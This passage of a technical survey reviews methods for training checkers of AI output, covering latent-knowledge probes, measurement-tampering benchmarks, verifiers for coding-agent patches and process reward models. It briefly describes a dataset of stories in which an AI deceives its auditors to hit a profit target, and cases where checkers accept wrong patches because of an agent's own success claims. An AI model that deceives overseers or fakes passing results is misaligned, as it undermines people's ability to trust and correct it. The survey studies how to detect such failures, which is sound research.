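The set-up favoured the probes, though. Mallen and colleagues mostly added Bob's mistakes by making a small adjustment to models that had already learned much about the world, so a representation of the right answer could easily survive. When they retrained all of a model's weights instead, the score on the harder test fell from 76% to 69% (over a slightly smaller set of models). Scores also varied between tasks, from 40% on science questions to 92% on judging whether a review was positive. And a probe can only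 find a correct judgment that the model already represents, so it would not help if the model had no representation of whether a memo's proposal is sound.

Later work has tried other ways of extracting hidden information. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained a model to give hints about a secret word without stating it. They recovered the word by questioning the model and by examining its internals. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside the model to reveal what the model has represented, whereas earlier methods trained an outside decoder. The model in the secret-word experiment had a definite fact to conceal, so recovering that fact is only weak evidence about judgments a model may never have formed.

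Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, studied an oracle that can be fooled. Each case in their four datasets has several measurements of whether some outcome occurred. In a *trusted* set of easy cases, the measurements are always right. A larger *untrusted* set includes *fake positives*, where every measurement is positive although the outcome did not occur. The learner is given all the measurements but never the truth about untrusted cases. It is scored by the AUC for separating real positives from fake ones. There is no clear reason why a model that has only learned to predict the measurements would score well.

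One dataset resembles the situation of a code checker. Each case is a Python function with five to ten unit tests, and the trusted cases are functions of at most four lines. In a simplified example of a fake positive, a function that should add two numbers doubles the first instead, and passes because the tests try only 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. None of the specialised methods performed nearly as well as a model trained on the true labels, and the simple baselines did better than most of them. The model's weakness may partly explain these results, since its AUC for predicting individual test results was only 0.77. Roger and colleagues also included the tests in the prompt, which developers would not normally do and which makes oracle prediction easier.

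On the other three datasets, some methods did beat the baselines. In one, short programs act on a vault that contains a diamond, and three printed measurements indicate whether the diamond is still there. The most consistently useful method uses cases where the measurements disagree. If two are positive and one is negative, something has probably interfered with them. A probe learns to recognise signs of interference from these cases and is then used to detect them in cases where all three measurements are positive. The method needs several measurements per case, so Hu and Chong's single pass-or-fail label would not be enough, though the results of individual tests might be.

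Another dataset has stories about an AI system that must reach a profit target and may deceive its auditors instead. Some probes trained on the trusted set, which had perfectly accurate labels for easy cases, had AUCs well below 0.5 on harder cases, meaning they tended to score fake successes above real ones.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, obtained more encouraging results by changing only the difficulty. They trained generators and checkers on levels 1 to 3 of the competition problems in the MATH dataset and tested them on all five levels. One use of a checker was *weighted voting*, in which the generator writes many solutions and each solution's vote for its answer is weighted by the checker's score. This beat a plain majority vote, by a larger margin on the hard problems. With 1,024 solutions per problem, a 34-billion-parameter generator reached 52.5%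 on the whole test. Plain majority votes over 256 solutions reached at most 46.0% for generators trained on the easy levels.

The comparison with majority voting helps to separate the rules. A majority vote selects the answer that the generator gives most often. Sun and colleagues started their checkers from the same family of models, so a checker that followed the own-answer rule would mostly repeat that choice. The checkers' extra accuracy over majority voting suggests that they learned something about the reasoning itself, although they could also have learned which styles of working tend to go with right answers.

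The gains were much smaller when Sun and colleagues used the checker's scores as a reward for training a 7-billion-parameter generator:

| Generator's training | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of solutions to easy problems | 28.2% | 12.2% |
| Then reinforcement learning with the answer key, easy problems only | 42.0% | 14.1% |
| Then reinforcement learning with the key for easy problems and the checker for all | 45.4% | 14.9% |

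The last two rows differ by 0.8 points on the hard problems, or about two problems. With a different set of training solutions, the gain was 0.7 points. Sun and colleagues' main claim is that supervision on easy problems can beat earlier training on the full range. This is correct for the overall score, but most of the improvement came on the easy levels.

A smaller experiment with code was consistent with the voting results. Sun and colleagues trained a checker on introductory programming problems and had it pick from 16 attempts at each harder one. With 34-billion-parameter models, the share of interview-level problems solved rose from 6.0% for a single attempt to 10.7% (about 14 more problems out of 300), and the share of competition problems solved rose from 1% to 3% (two more out of 100). In both mathematics and code, the hard problems had the same format and the same kind of definite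 answer as the easy ones, so resemblance to earlier good work could still be a useful guide, which it might not be for a memo.

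## Checkers trained on unit-test results

Unlike a self-contained programming exercise, a patch to a real repository changes a few lines among hundreds of thousands. Unit tests can show whether the patch works only if someone has written tests for the issue and set up an environment where the code runs. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) spent about 200 hours of human work preparing 2,438 issues from 11 Python projects this way for *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*. A checker that could predict the test results by reading would avoid that work on new issues, and developers could use it where no tests exist.

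### Predicting a test result by reading

Pan and colleagues' checker reads the issue, the agent's record (each command or edit and its result) and the patch, then answers with a single token, yes or no. Training is ordinary next-token prediction on that answer, and the loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer.

Pan and colleagues turn this answer into a score with the same ratio that SWE-RM later used. A language model computes a raw score z for every token in its vocabulary and makes the probabilities proportional to eᶻ, so all the tokens other than "yes" and "no" cancel:

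s = e^z(yes) / (e^z(yes) + e^z(no)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(z(yes) − z(no))).

The checker's score s therefore depends only on the difference between two raw scores. A difference of 0 gives 0.5, a difference of 2 gives 0.88 and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. A developer can use s to rank two attempts that would both get a yes.

Pan and colleagues trained a checker on equal numbers of successful and failed records, 1,318 of each. With very unequal numbers, a checker can reach a low loss early in training by always favouring the more common answer. About a third of the successes came from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the rest came from the weaker generator that the checker would later judge. Choosing from eight attempts at each SWE-bench Verified issue, the checker trained on this mixture picked a correct one 27% of the time, while a checker trained only on the two stronger models' records levelled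 off at about 22%. A single attempt by the generator was correct 20.6% of the time, so the checker trained only on the stronger models' records was little better than no checker.

The best version of the checker picked a correct patch from 16 attempts for 32.0% of issues. At least one of the 16 was correct for 42.8% of issues, so the checker achieved about half of the possible gain from choosing among attempts. The training issues came from different projects than the test issues, which makes this a fairly demanding test of how well the checker works without unit-test results.

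### Larger checkers and more records

Later checkers kept the same basic design. The table shows the share of SWE-bench Verified issues resolved:

| Checker | Attempts to choose from | Single attempt | Checker's pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | 16 | 20.6% | 32.0% |
| Jain and colleagues | 26 | 34.4% | 42.8% |
| Shum and colleagues, weaker generator | 32 | 51.6% | 62.0% |
| Shum and colleagues, stronger generator | 32 | 67.0% | 74.6% |

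Most of the rise from row to row comes from better generators, so the table says little about which checker is best.

Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *R2E-Gym*, investigated what such a checker pays attention to. They trained versions of it with parts of the input removed:

| What the checker reads | Accuracy | Right picks from 26 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Patch and full record | 71.8% | 42.8% |
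| The same without the agent's written thoughts | 68.8% | 41.4% |
| Patch only | 68.0% | 37.6% |

Only the patch determines whether the tests pass, so Jain and colleagues conclude that the checker relies heavily on other cues, especially the agent's thoughts. In one wrong attempt that the checker accepted, the passages with the highest attention scores were the agent's claims of success, including "Ensured edge cases are handled". This would be an example of the resemblance rule described in the previous section.

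The figures support a milder conclusion. Removing the thoughts lowered performance by 1.4 points, or seven issues out of 500, compared with 5.2 points for removing the whole record. The rest of the record includes the output of commands and of any tests the agent ran itself, which is real evidence about the patch that a careful human reviewer would also want to see.

Jain and colleagues also trained a second model to write new tests for each issue. Picking patches by these tests alone gave 43.7%, about the same as the checker. For most issues, fewer than a fifth of the generated tests separated the best-ranked correct patches from the best-ranked incorrect ones, and a few tests passed incorrect patches and failed correct ones. Combining the two methods gave 51.0%. The system kept the patches that the checker scored highest, ranked them by the number of tests they passed, and broke ties by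 the checker's score. Developers can therefore use test results as well as a checker's reading when the output is code that can run, but not when it is a design memo.

In SWE-RM, Shum and colleagues studied how the amount of training data affects checkers. Checkers trained on fewer than 5,000 records could get worse at selection as the number of attempts grew, because each additional attempt is another chance for an incorrect one to get the highest score. Selection improved up to about 25,000 records, and increasing the number to 100,000 mainly improved calibration.

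The checker also did better when it could read longer text. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, it could read only one record in 200, and its picks for the stronger generator were right 66.8% of the time, no better than single attempts. With a limit of 256,000 tokens, it could read every record, and its picks were right 74.4% of the time.

Shum and colleagues also ran Pan and colleagues' checker on the newer generators. On the weaker one, its AUC was 0.776, almost equal to SWE-RM's 0.783, but its picks were right 51.2% of the time, slightly below the 51.6% for a single attempt. SWE-RM's picks were right 62.0% of the time. Record length may be part of the reason, since Pan and colleagues trained on records of at most 32,000 tokens and only about one in eight of the newer records is that short. This result shows that a small checker trained on test results can fail at selection even on the benchmark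 it was built for.

### Three stages of SWE-CRITIX

Hu and Chong trained a checker that reasons in writing before it answers. They set aside a fifth of the issues, with all their records, for testing and trained on about 119,000 of the other records. For the first stage of training, they took one successful and one failed record from each issue that had both. GPT-5.5 compared the two and explained what each agent did, where it went wrong and why it succeeded or failed. Hu and Chong then rewrote each explanation as if it concerned a single record and fine-tuned the checker on the results. The second record is privileged information in the looser sense, because it shaped the explanation but the deployed checker never sees it.

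For the reinforcement learning that followed, Hu and Chong used all the remaining failures and an equal number of successes, drawn from as many issues as possible.

| Stage | Accuracy | Successes recognised | Failures recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 57% | 85% | under 1% |
| After fine-tuning | 66% | 67% | 62% |
| After reinforcement learning | 78% | 85% | 64% |

The fine-tuned checker was 66% accurate, no better than accepting every record. Fine-tuning taught it to recognise failures, but it also began rejecting a third of the good patches. After reinforcement learning, the checker no longer made most of those wrongful rejections, but it caught only slightly more failures. Hu and Chong have not yet tried reinforcement learning without fine-tuning first, so it is unknown how much the paired explanations contributed.

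The trained checker's accuracy also varied widely with the source of the issues. It was 82% on issues from SWE-smith and 78% on those from SWE-rebench, but only 62% on those from R2E-Gym, where accepting everything would have scored 68%. Hu and Chong suggest that the checker saw too few R2E-Gym records in training. Noisier labels could also explain the result, since Jain and colleagues built R2E-Gym partly from issue descriptions and tests written by a model. Either way, the checker would be much less useful to a developer whose issues resembled those in R2E-Gym than its average accuracy suggests.

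### The share of good patches changes what a yes means

Suppose a developer gives the trained checker 1,000 patches, of which 660 are good. It accepts 85% of the good ones, or 561, and 36% of the 340 bad ones, or 122. Of the 683 accepted patches, 82% are good.

Now suppose the issues are much harder and only 100 of the 1,000 patches are good. The same checker, with the same recognition rates, accepts 85 good patches and 324 bad ones, so only 21% of the accepted patches are good.

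The general rule is simplest in odds. If π is the share of good patches, then

odds that an accepted patch is good = π/(1 − π) × 0.85/0.36.

When the checker accepts a patch, the odds that the patch is good rise by a factor of about 2.4, whatever they were before. Odds of about 2 to 1 become 4.6 to 1, and odds of 1 to 9 become 1 to 3.8. Starting from odds of 1 to 9, the checker would have to reject about 98% of bad patches while still accepting 85% of good ones for 82% of accepted patches to be good.

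The checker's rejections are more informative than its acceptances in that setting. It rejects 591 of the 1,000 patches, and only 15 of those are good. It would therefore make sense to discard the patches it rejects and have a person review the rest, rather than merging them automatically.

This assumes that the recognition rates hold on harder issues, which is optimistic. On the R2E-Gym issues, the checker recognised 67% of successes and 52% of failures. At those rates, if 10% of all patches are good, only 13% of the patches it accepts are good.

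The share of good patches also affects scores, through the balance of the training data. Shum and colleagues varied the ratio of successes to failures. On their stronger generator, which succeeds about two thirds of the time, a checker trained at 2:1 had an AUC of 0.755, and one trained at 1:8 had 0.738, so both ranked records about equally well. But the average gap between the scores and the true success rates rose from 0.12 to 0.54. The odds calculation predicts roughly this. A checker that has seen one success for every eight failures will give a typical record a score of about 0.11, when the true chance is 0.67. (Matching the ratio to the generator can't be the whole story, because 2:1 also gave the best calibration on the weaker generator, which succeeds only half the time.)

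A developer who knows the true share of good patches can correct the scores by rescaling the odds. Without an oracle, the developer can estimate that share only from how often the checker accepts patches. If SWE-CRITIX accepted 41% of a new batch, its known recognition rates would imply that about 10% of the batch was good. But this calculation assumes that those rates apply to the new batch, which is in doubt.

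### What the tests leave out

So far, code has counted as good if it passes the tests. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared test results with the judgement of maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project. Four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches for SWE-bench Verified issues and 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years earlier. Nearly all the AI-written patches had passed the tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

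The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so their decisions are a noisy oracle. METR adjusted for this by dividing every acceptance rate by 68%. For example, if maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, the adjusted rate is 50%. Even after this adjustment, about half of the AI patches that passed the tests were not good enough to merge.

Some of the rejected patches did not fix the issue or broke other code. The tests should have failed these, just as they should have failed the Django patches that worked only when the password was text. Better tests could correct these labels before a checker is trained on them. Other rejected patches worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Even perfect tests would label these as successes, because unit tests are not meant to measure style.

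METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favored the agents. But the agents were also at a disadvantage, because they had one attempt and no feedback, while human contributors usually revise their work after review. The newest model included was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which later models have surpassed. These caveats don't change the main point for checkers, which is that a patch can receive a positive label even though a maintainer would send it back.

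The tests here seem to reject valid patches less often than they pass invalid ones. The maintainers reviewed a small sample of patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue. This somewhat eases OpenAI's concern about overly strict tests, although people had already screened SWE-bench Verified to remove such tests.

METR's *Research Update* (2025), an earlier and smaller comparison, found worse results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests in 38% of its attempts at 18 issues from two large projects. METR staff reviewed 15 of its patches, four of which had passed the tests, and judged none of them ready to merge. All four passing patches lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation and one did not implement the main function correctly. The reviewers estimated that such patches needed another 26 minutes of work on average,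 compared with 1.3 hours for a person to do the whole task. The patches they rejected were therefore often unfinished but still had some value.

We can combine these results with the 82% from the base-rate example. If a maintainer would accept half of all test-passing patches, and the checker can't tell which half, then about 41% of the patches the checker accepts would be acceptable to a maintainer. The second assumption may be too pessimistic, since sloppy patches might also look less likely to pass. But the training doesn't reward the checker for distinguishing clean passing patches from messy ones.

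### Checkers scored on what developers did

METR studied the labels, whereas Wang and colleagues tested the checkers themselves against two proxy outcomes, merging and code survival. They divided each conversation between a developer and the coding agent into *segments*, each of which starts with a request from the developer and ends when the agent reports that it has finished.

A merge label applies to a whole *pull request*, the formal proposal to add code to a project. Every segment that contributed to the pull request gets the same label, even if later work overwrote what the agent did in that segment. Code survival is more specific:

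survival = lines from the segment that remain in the final merged change / all lines the segment added or modified.

If the agent wrote 200 lines in a segment and 150 remain, the survival score is 0.75. Only 6% of segments had a merge label and 4% had a survival score, partly because Wang and colleagues left out cases where they could not tell which segment produced the code.

Neither merging nor rejection measures correctness. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Barnett, 2026) followed 6,774 merged pull requests by coding agents and found that the odds of a later fix were 1.62 times those for human pull requests in the same projects. Merging therefore overstates how finished the agents' work is. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026) reports that maintainers usually gave no reason when they closed or flagged pull requests as low-quality AI output, and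 that the reasons they did give ranged from failed builds to "looks AI to me". A checker trained on rejections could learn to predict maintainers' reactions without learning whether the code works.

To get more training signal from the unlabelled segments, Wang and colleagues defined 24 *rubrics*, features that a model can look for in a record. Thirteen describe the agent's behaviour, such as misunderstanding the request, skipping tests or repeating a failed action three times. Nine describe the user's next message, including its tone and whether the user asks for the work to be undone. Two concern technical faults. OpenAI's o3 model labelled all the segments, and the checker learned to predict these labels along with the outcome. The user's next message is privileged information, since o3 could read it but the checker must judge the segment without it. This resembles Vapnik and Izmailov's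 "knowledge transfer", in which the learner predicts useful features of the hidden material from what it can see.

Wang and colleagues scored each checker on the proxy it had trained on. They also had it pick from eight attempts at 148 SWE-bench issues on which some attempts had succeeded and others had failed:

| Training | AUC on real outcomes | Right picks on SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark records only | 0.48 merging, 0.45 survival | 45.6% |
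| With real merge labels | 0.64 merging | 57.1% |
| With real merge labels and rubrics | 0.58 merging | 72.1% |
| With real survival labels | 0.65 survival | 63.6% |
| With real survival labels and rubrics | 0.69 survival | 73.8% |
| Random choice | 0.50 | 57.9% |

The benchmark-only checker's AUCs are not clearly below 0.5, because the test segments came from only 386 conversations.

The AUC of 0.69 depends on how code survival was scored. That checker treated a segment as a success only if all its code survived. The AUC fell to 0.54 when Wang and colleagues counted survival of at least half the code as a success, and to 0.51 when they trained the checker to predict the exact fraction that survived. Rubrics also lowered the AUC on merging from 0.64 to 0.58. They helped most clearly in choosing among SWE-bench attempts, where they added 10 to 15 points.

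### Carrying over between generators

The SWE-bench attempts came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, four per issue from each. Wang and colleagues compared picks from each model's four attempts with random picks:

| Training | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | All eight attempts together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark records only | +3.9 | −8.8 | −12.3 |
| With real survival labels | +7.0 | −8.1 | +5.7 |
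| With real survival labels and rubrics | +3.9 | +2.6 | +15.9 |

Without rubrics, the checkers helped with one generator but did harm with the other, even when their training included real outcomes. Wang and colleagues conclude that the rubrics direct the checker towards signs of failure that different generators share.

The last column needs a different explanation. The best checker gained 3.9 and 2.6 points when choosing among one generator's attempts, but 15.9 when choosing among both generators' attempts. The larger number of attempts doesn't explain the difference, since the checker gained 14.8 points with only four attempts drawn from the combined pool. More likely, it recognised which generator had written each record and favoured the one that succeeds more often. The benchmark-only checker may have favoured the weaker generator, which would explain why it did so much worse than chance.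 If the best checker did recognise the generators, much of its headline gain comes from telling them apart and would disappear for a developer who uses only one.

But a checker can do nearly as well on a generator it wasn't trained on as one trained on that generator. Shum and colleagues trained one checker only on records from Claude Sonnet 4 and another only on records from the generator it would judge. On their weaker generator, the first checker's picks were right 58.2% of the time and the second's 58.6%. On the stronger one, the figures were 70.6% and 71.0%.

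### Why the benchmark-only checker failed

Wang and colleagues attribute the failure on real work to a mismatch between passing tests and succeeding in practice. Their best evidence is how differently the rubrics relate to success in the two settings. The table shows how much the success rate changes, in percentage points, when a record has the feature:

| Feature of the record | SWE-bench | Real work |
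|---|---|---|
| Incomplete implementation | −21 | +1 |
| Insufficient testing | −21 | −1 |
| Insufficient debugging | −18 | +2 |
| Repeating a failed action | −20 | +6 |
| Misunderstanding the request | −25 | −5 |

A checker that learned from tests to penalise incomplete or repetitive work would have learned cues that are almost useless for predicting real outcomes. This makes sense, because a developer can finish an incomplete patch or help an agent that is stuck, and the code then survives. Noise in the proxies would also shrink these differences towards zero, but random noise alone would not make repetition a sign of success. (People may simply persist longer with work that they are determined to merge.)

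But the mismatch can't explain the SWE-bench column of the earlier results. The benchmark-only checker still picked worse than chance there, even though tests were the standard, exactly as in training. So the checker had a problem that wasn't limited to real work.

The small training set is an obvious possible explanation. The checker was trained on 4,238 records, and Shum and colleagues found that with training sets in this size range, selection can get worse as attempts are added. Hu and Chong used nearly 30 times as many records. Pan and colleagues' checker, trained on even fewer, likewise had a respectable AUC on newer generators but was useless for selecting among attempts.

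Quantity alone doesn't explain the results on real work, though. Adding only 4,266 segments with survival labels to the same benchmark records raised the AUC on survival from 0.45 to 0.65, without any rubrics. So a few thousand labels are enough to learn something about real outcomes, provided they come from real work. It is unclear which property of those segments helped, because they had a different kind of label, came from longer conversations with real users, and covered a different mix of tasks. Some of the improvement could also come from recognising the kinds of projects where most of what an agent writes survives.

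Other results suggest that the two standards overlap considerably. Training on the same 4,266 segments, which no test had graded, raised the share of right picks on SWE-bench from 45.6% to 63.6%. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned a generator on 3,673 segments whose code had survived completely, which raised the share of SWE-bench issues it resolved from 46.6% to 50.4%. Fine-tuning it on random segments instead gave 46.2%. Selecting segments by survival should not have helped if survival had little to do with whether code works.

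Several causes probably contributed. The checker likely had too few records to learn cues that hold across generators, and some of the cues it did learn probably predict test results much better than they predict what developers keep. Scoring a well-trained test-based checker on the same real segments could separate these causes. Hu and Chong have released theirs, so the experiment would not require repeating their 533 hours of reinforcement learning. An AUC well above 0.5 would mean that Wang and colleagues' result is due more to the small training set than to the use of unit tests. If the AUC were near 0.5, that would suggest that even well-trained checkers of this kind may not work where there are no tests.

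## Checkers trained on proof-tool labels and answer keys

Unit tests give one verdict on a whole patch. In logic and mathematics, a proof tool can check and label each step of an argument separately. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used such labels to train process reward models in *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*. In their method, FoVer, a language model writes solutions in a formal language, a proof tool marks each step right or wrong, and a checker learns to predict the marks. They then tested whether the checker could find mistakes in reasoning written in ordinary English, which the proof tools cannot read.

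### Marking steps with a solver

One of the tools is Z3, a program that works out whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. Suppose the premises are A → B ("if A, then B"), B → C and A, and the question is whether C follows. A model correctly answers that it does, in two steps:

Step 1: from A → B and A, conclude B.

Step 2: from B and A → B, conclude C.

To check a step, the solver takes the statements that the step cites, adds the opposite of its conclusion, and looks for a way to make them all true. If there is none, the cited statements force the conclusion and the step is valid. A → B means the same as "not A, or B", so with ¬ for "not", ∨ for "or" and ∧ for "and", the two checks are

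Step 1: (¬A ∨ B) ∧ A ∧ ¬B

Step 2: B ∧ (¬A ∨ B) ∧ ¬C.

The first formula requires A to be true and B to be false, but that makes the bracket false, so no assignment satisfies the formula and step 1 is correct. The second formula is satisfied when B is true and C is false, whatever A is, so step 2 is wrong. It should have cited B → C. Grading by answer key would have marked this solution correct because its final answer is right.

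The same slip appears in the real training data. One model had to decide whether ¬B followed from a list of facts. It cited a fact about a different statement, BA, although another fact on the list included ¬B outright. Z3 marked the step incorrect even though its conclusion was true.

The other half of the data consists of proofs in the proof assistant Isabelle about grade-school word problems. Isabelle normally stops at the first error, so Kamoi and colleagues checked each step in a separate run. In each run, they marked all the other steps with "sorry", a keyword that makes Isabelle accept a step without proof. Two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, wrote the 40,000 steps in the finished set, half of which are wrong.

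As with Lean, the labels do not show whether the formal statement matches the intended meaning. A language model translated the word problems into Isabelle, and in one published example it calculated Simon's age in 2010 by adding 2010 − 2022 + 2005 to his current age of 57, which makes him about 2,000 years old. The step that fills in these numbers still counts as correct.

### Step labels from an answer key

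For solutions in ordinary English, developers often get step labels from an answer key instead. A model reads the problem and the first few steps of a solution, and finishes the solution n times. The latest step's score is the share of these continuations, or *roll-outs*, that reach the right answer:

q = (roll-outs that reach the right answer)/n.

Several of the checkers that Kamoi and colleagues used for comparison had labels from eight roll-outs per step, so a ten-step solution took 80.

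The labels are noisy in both directions. Suppose a developer counts a step as right if at least one of eight roll-outs succeeds. If a step is wrong but the model repairs the mistake a quarter of the time, at least one roll-out succeeds with probability 1 − 0.75⁸, or 90%, so the step is usually labelled right. If a step is right but the problem is so hard that the model finishes it correctly one time in ten, all eight roll-outs fail with probability 0.9⁸, or 43%, and the step is then labelled wrong. A stricter cut-off would reduce the first kind of error and increase the second. The underlying problem is that q measures how well one particular model does from that point on, which is only loosely related to whether the step is valid.

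Human labels have problems too. ProcessBench is a collection of maths solutions in which people marked the first wrong step. Kamoi and colleagues report that its makers discarded 30% of the solutions because the annotators disagreed too much.

### From formal steps to ordinary text

Kamoi and colleagues tested their checkers on ProcessBench. Training on formal steps raised the Llama checker's AUC for spotting wrong steps from 67.4 to 77.3 out of 100, and the Qwen checker's from 75.9 to 85.8. The gains were about as large on olympiad-level problems as on grade-school ones, even though the mathematical half of the training data came from grade-school problems. The baselines were the same models before any training as checkers, so part of the gain may come from learning what the task is.

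Better error detection improved selection only slightly. When the checkers picked from seven attempts at each maths problem, the average share of correct picks rose from 53.0% to 54.7% with Llama and from 64.8% to 66.2% with Qwen.

The next test used tasks unlike the training data. Language inference asks whether one sentence follows from another. The three tasks from BIG-Bench Hard involve finding a free slot in a timetable, tracking objects as people swap them, and sorting words. MMLU-Pro is a set of difficult exam questions, here without the mathematical ones. The table shows the percentage of right picks from seven attempts:

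| Task | Llama, untrained | Llama, trained | Qwen, untrained | Qwen, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language inference | 47.8 | 55.6 | 58.4 | 58.4 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 74.0 | 80.0 | 69.7 | 70.7 |
| MMLU-Pro without maths | 56.8 | 54.8 | 58.0 | 60.4 |

The Llama checker's gains in the first two rows were statistically significant. Its loss on MMLU-Pro was five questions out of 250, and none of the Qwen checker's changes was significant.

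The Llama results suggest that the training helps when the question contains everything needed to judge an answer. Language inference is close to the logic task in FoVer, and a timetable puzzle includes all the facts needed to solve it. An exam question in history or law depends on outside knowledge, which training on formal proofs does not provide. One exception is another Qwen-based checker, which was trained on human step labels for mathematics but still improved significantly on the non-mathematical MMLU-Pro questions, to 62.0%.

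The training may mostly teach a model to use abilities it already has. Training on a quarter of the data gave nearly the same results as training on all of it, and better models gained less. On five tasks, the newer Qwen3 4B improved only from 86.5% to 87.2%. If this explanation is right, today's much stronger models would gain less from the same data.

Kamoi and colleagues also ask why judging seems to transfer better than solving. Earlier researchers had trained models to write formal logic proofs, and found little improvement in general reasoning until they translated the proofs into ordinary language. Kamoi and colleagues think this is because a solver trained on formal proofs learns to write in symbols, which doesn't suit ordinary questions, while a checker writes "correct" or "incorrect" whatever the input looks like. This is plausible, but they did not test it by training the same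 model both ways. The explanation also accounts better for why the training does little harm than for why the skill carries over.

Exact labels do not guarantee good transfer. Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, started from correct logical arguments, planted an error at a chosen step, and used a prover to confirm that the step no longer followed. The prover then recomputed the later steps as if the error were true. Training on these arguments helped a Llama checker pick better answers to logic questions, raising the average score from 0.528 to 0.591. On ProcessBench, its F1 score, which combines finding the first error in wrong solutions with accepting right ones, rose from 4.1 to only 19.2 out of 100. This F1 score isn't comparable with the AUCs above, because locating the first error is harder than ranking steps. The planted errors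 came from a fixed set of templates, whereas FoVer used mistakes that models had actually made, and this difference may matter as much as label accuracy.

### Too strict for the job

A checker trained on a formal tool's labels can become stricter than the work requires. In one problem from Kamoi and colleagues' tests, the goal is to find the whole number x with 3/5 < x/7 < 7/9. One solution correctly reached 189 < 45x < 245, then divided by 45 to get 4.2 < x < 5.44. The exact upper limit is 5.444…, but the rounding cannot affect the answer, which is 5. The untrained Llama model gave this step a score of 1.00, while the trained checker gave it 0.68. Because a solution's overall score was its lowest step score, one harmless approximation can rank a correct solution below a wrong one.

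Checkers can also be too strict even when they are given the correct answer. *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested models that only decide whether a response agrees with a reference answer. The specialised model with the best overall accuracy judged 83% of maths responses correctly but accepted only 54% of the right ones, compared with 94% in chemistry. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general model not trained as a checker, accepted 92% of the right maths responses, though its accuracy was lower, at 78%. The study found that specialised checkers struggle with varied ways of expressing an answer, and mathematics allows many.

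### From mathematics to law and philosophy

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VersaPRM*, took process reward models trained on mathematics and applied them to other subjects in MMLU-Pro. For each question, a generator wrote 16 solutions, and the checker's scores weighted their votes. The table compares one of the best open maths checkers with a plain majority vote:

| Subject | Majority vote | With the maths checker | Difference |
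|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.40% | 67.20% | +4.80 |
| Physics | 58.53% | 61.47% | +2.94 |
| Chemistry | 58.67% | 60.67% | +2.00 |
| Law | 35.93% | 36.28% | +0.35 |
| Philosophy | 44.83% | 45.17% | +0.34 |
| Biology | 75.38% | 75.69% | +0.31 |

With about 150 questions in each subject, a gain of 0.34 points equals about half a question. Weighted voting also hides a checker's failure, because a checker that gives every solution the same score reproduces the majority vote. When the maths checkers had to pick a single solution to each question outside mathematics, they did no better than the majority vote, even in related subjects such as physics.

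Zeng and colleagues then trained a new checker, VersaPRM, on 84,098 solutions from all 14 subjects. A larger language model with privileged access to the correct answer labelled the steps. Zeng and colleagues checked a small sample by hand and estimated that about 75% of the solutions had correct labels. When they removed both the answer and the definitions of good and bad steps from the labeller's prompt, agreement on the solutions it had called correct fell from 83% to 7%. They didn't test removing the answer alone, so its separate effect is unknown.

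In law, VersaPRM beat the majority vote by 7.9 points, while the maths checker beat it by 1.3. This is evidence that the training method works in other subjects, but not that a checker trained in one subject works in another. A control experiment suggests that the variety of subjects helped. A checker trained on a random sample from all subjects did better than one trained on the same amount of mathematics, and was slightly better even on mathematics.

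*ContextPRM* (2025) gives stronger evidence that a checker can carry over to new subjects. Its checker is given only the question, the previous step and the current step, and is trained to judge whether the move between the two steps makes sense. Outside mathematics and related sciences, it beat majority voting by 6.5 points, compared with 2.2 for VersaPRM and about 0.5 for maths checkers. Either the new labels or the new input format alone added only about half a point to VersaPRM's result, so the gain came from combining them. A version trained on just one non-mathematical subject also beat VersaPRM, which had been trained on far more of the tested subjects. In mathematics, ContextPRM scored 2.2 points lower than VersaPRM.

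### Step labels lose their advantage

*Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared four kinds of checker on the same subjects. Two only gave scores, and two wrote a critique first. In each pair, one learned from step labels and the other from outcome labels. For the score-only checkers, step labels worked better in mathematics, where people had written them. This advantage disappeared across the 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro, where a language model had written the step labels. The best checker overall wrote critiques and had learned only from outcome labels.

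Lee and colleagues also tested the trained checkers on medical and legal exams that were not in the training data. Both kinds of checker that wrote critiques did clearly better than those that only gave scores. Writing critiques is slow, however, and the best checker took over 100 times as long per solution as one that only gave a score.

Noisy step labels are one part of the explanation, and solution length is another. Suppose a checker wrongly faults 3% of good steps and rejects a solution if it faults any step. A correct solution of ten steps is accepted with probability 0.97¹⁰, or 74%, but one of 50 steps is accepted only 22% of the time. Lee and colleagues prove that, under some assumptions, the error of step-based scores grows with length in this way, while the error of a single overall score need not.

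Step-based checkers also do badly on solutions that recover from a mistake, since their training usually treats everything after the first error as wrong. In ProcessBench, 15.3% of the solutions contain a wrong step but end with the right answer. Scoring against the answer key counts rejecting these solutions as a mistake, even if two errors merely cancelled out, so the comparison somewhat favours checkers trained on outcome labels. Outcome-trained checkers do depend on the reasoning, though, since their accuracy fell sharply when Lee and colleagues replaced the intermediate steps with steps from other solutions.

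Whether to check steps or results also depends on the task. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) had models judge their own work and found that checking steps was better for mathematics and code, but much worse for following instructions. When someone asks for a summary without bullet points, a sensible plan for writing it does not help if the finished summary still has them.

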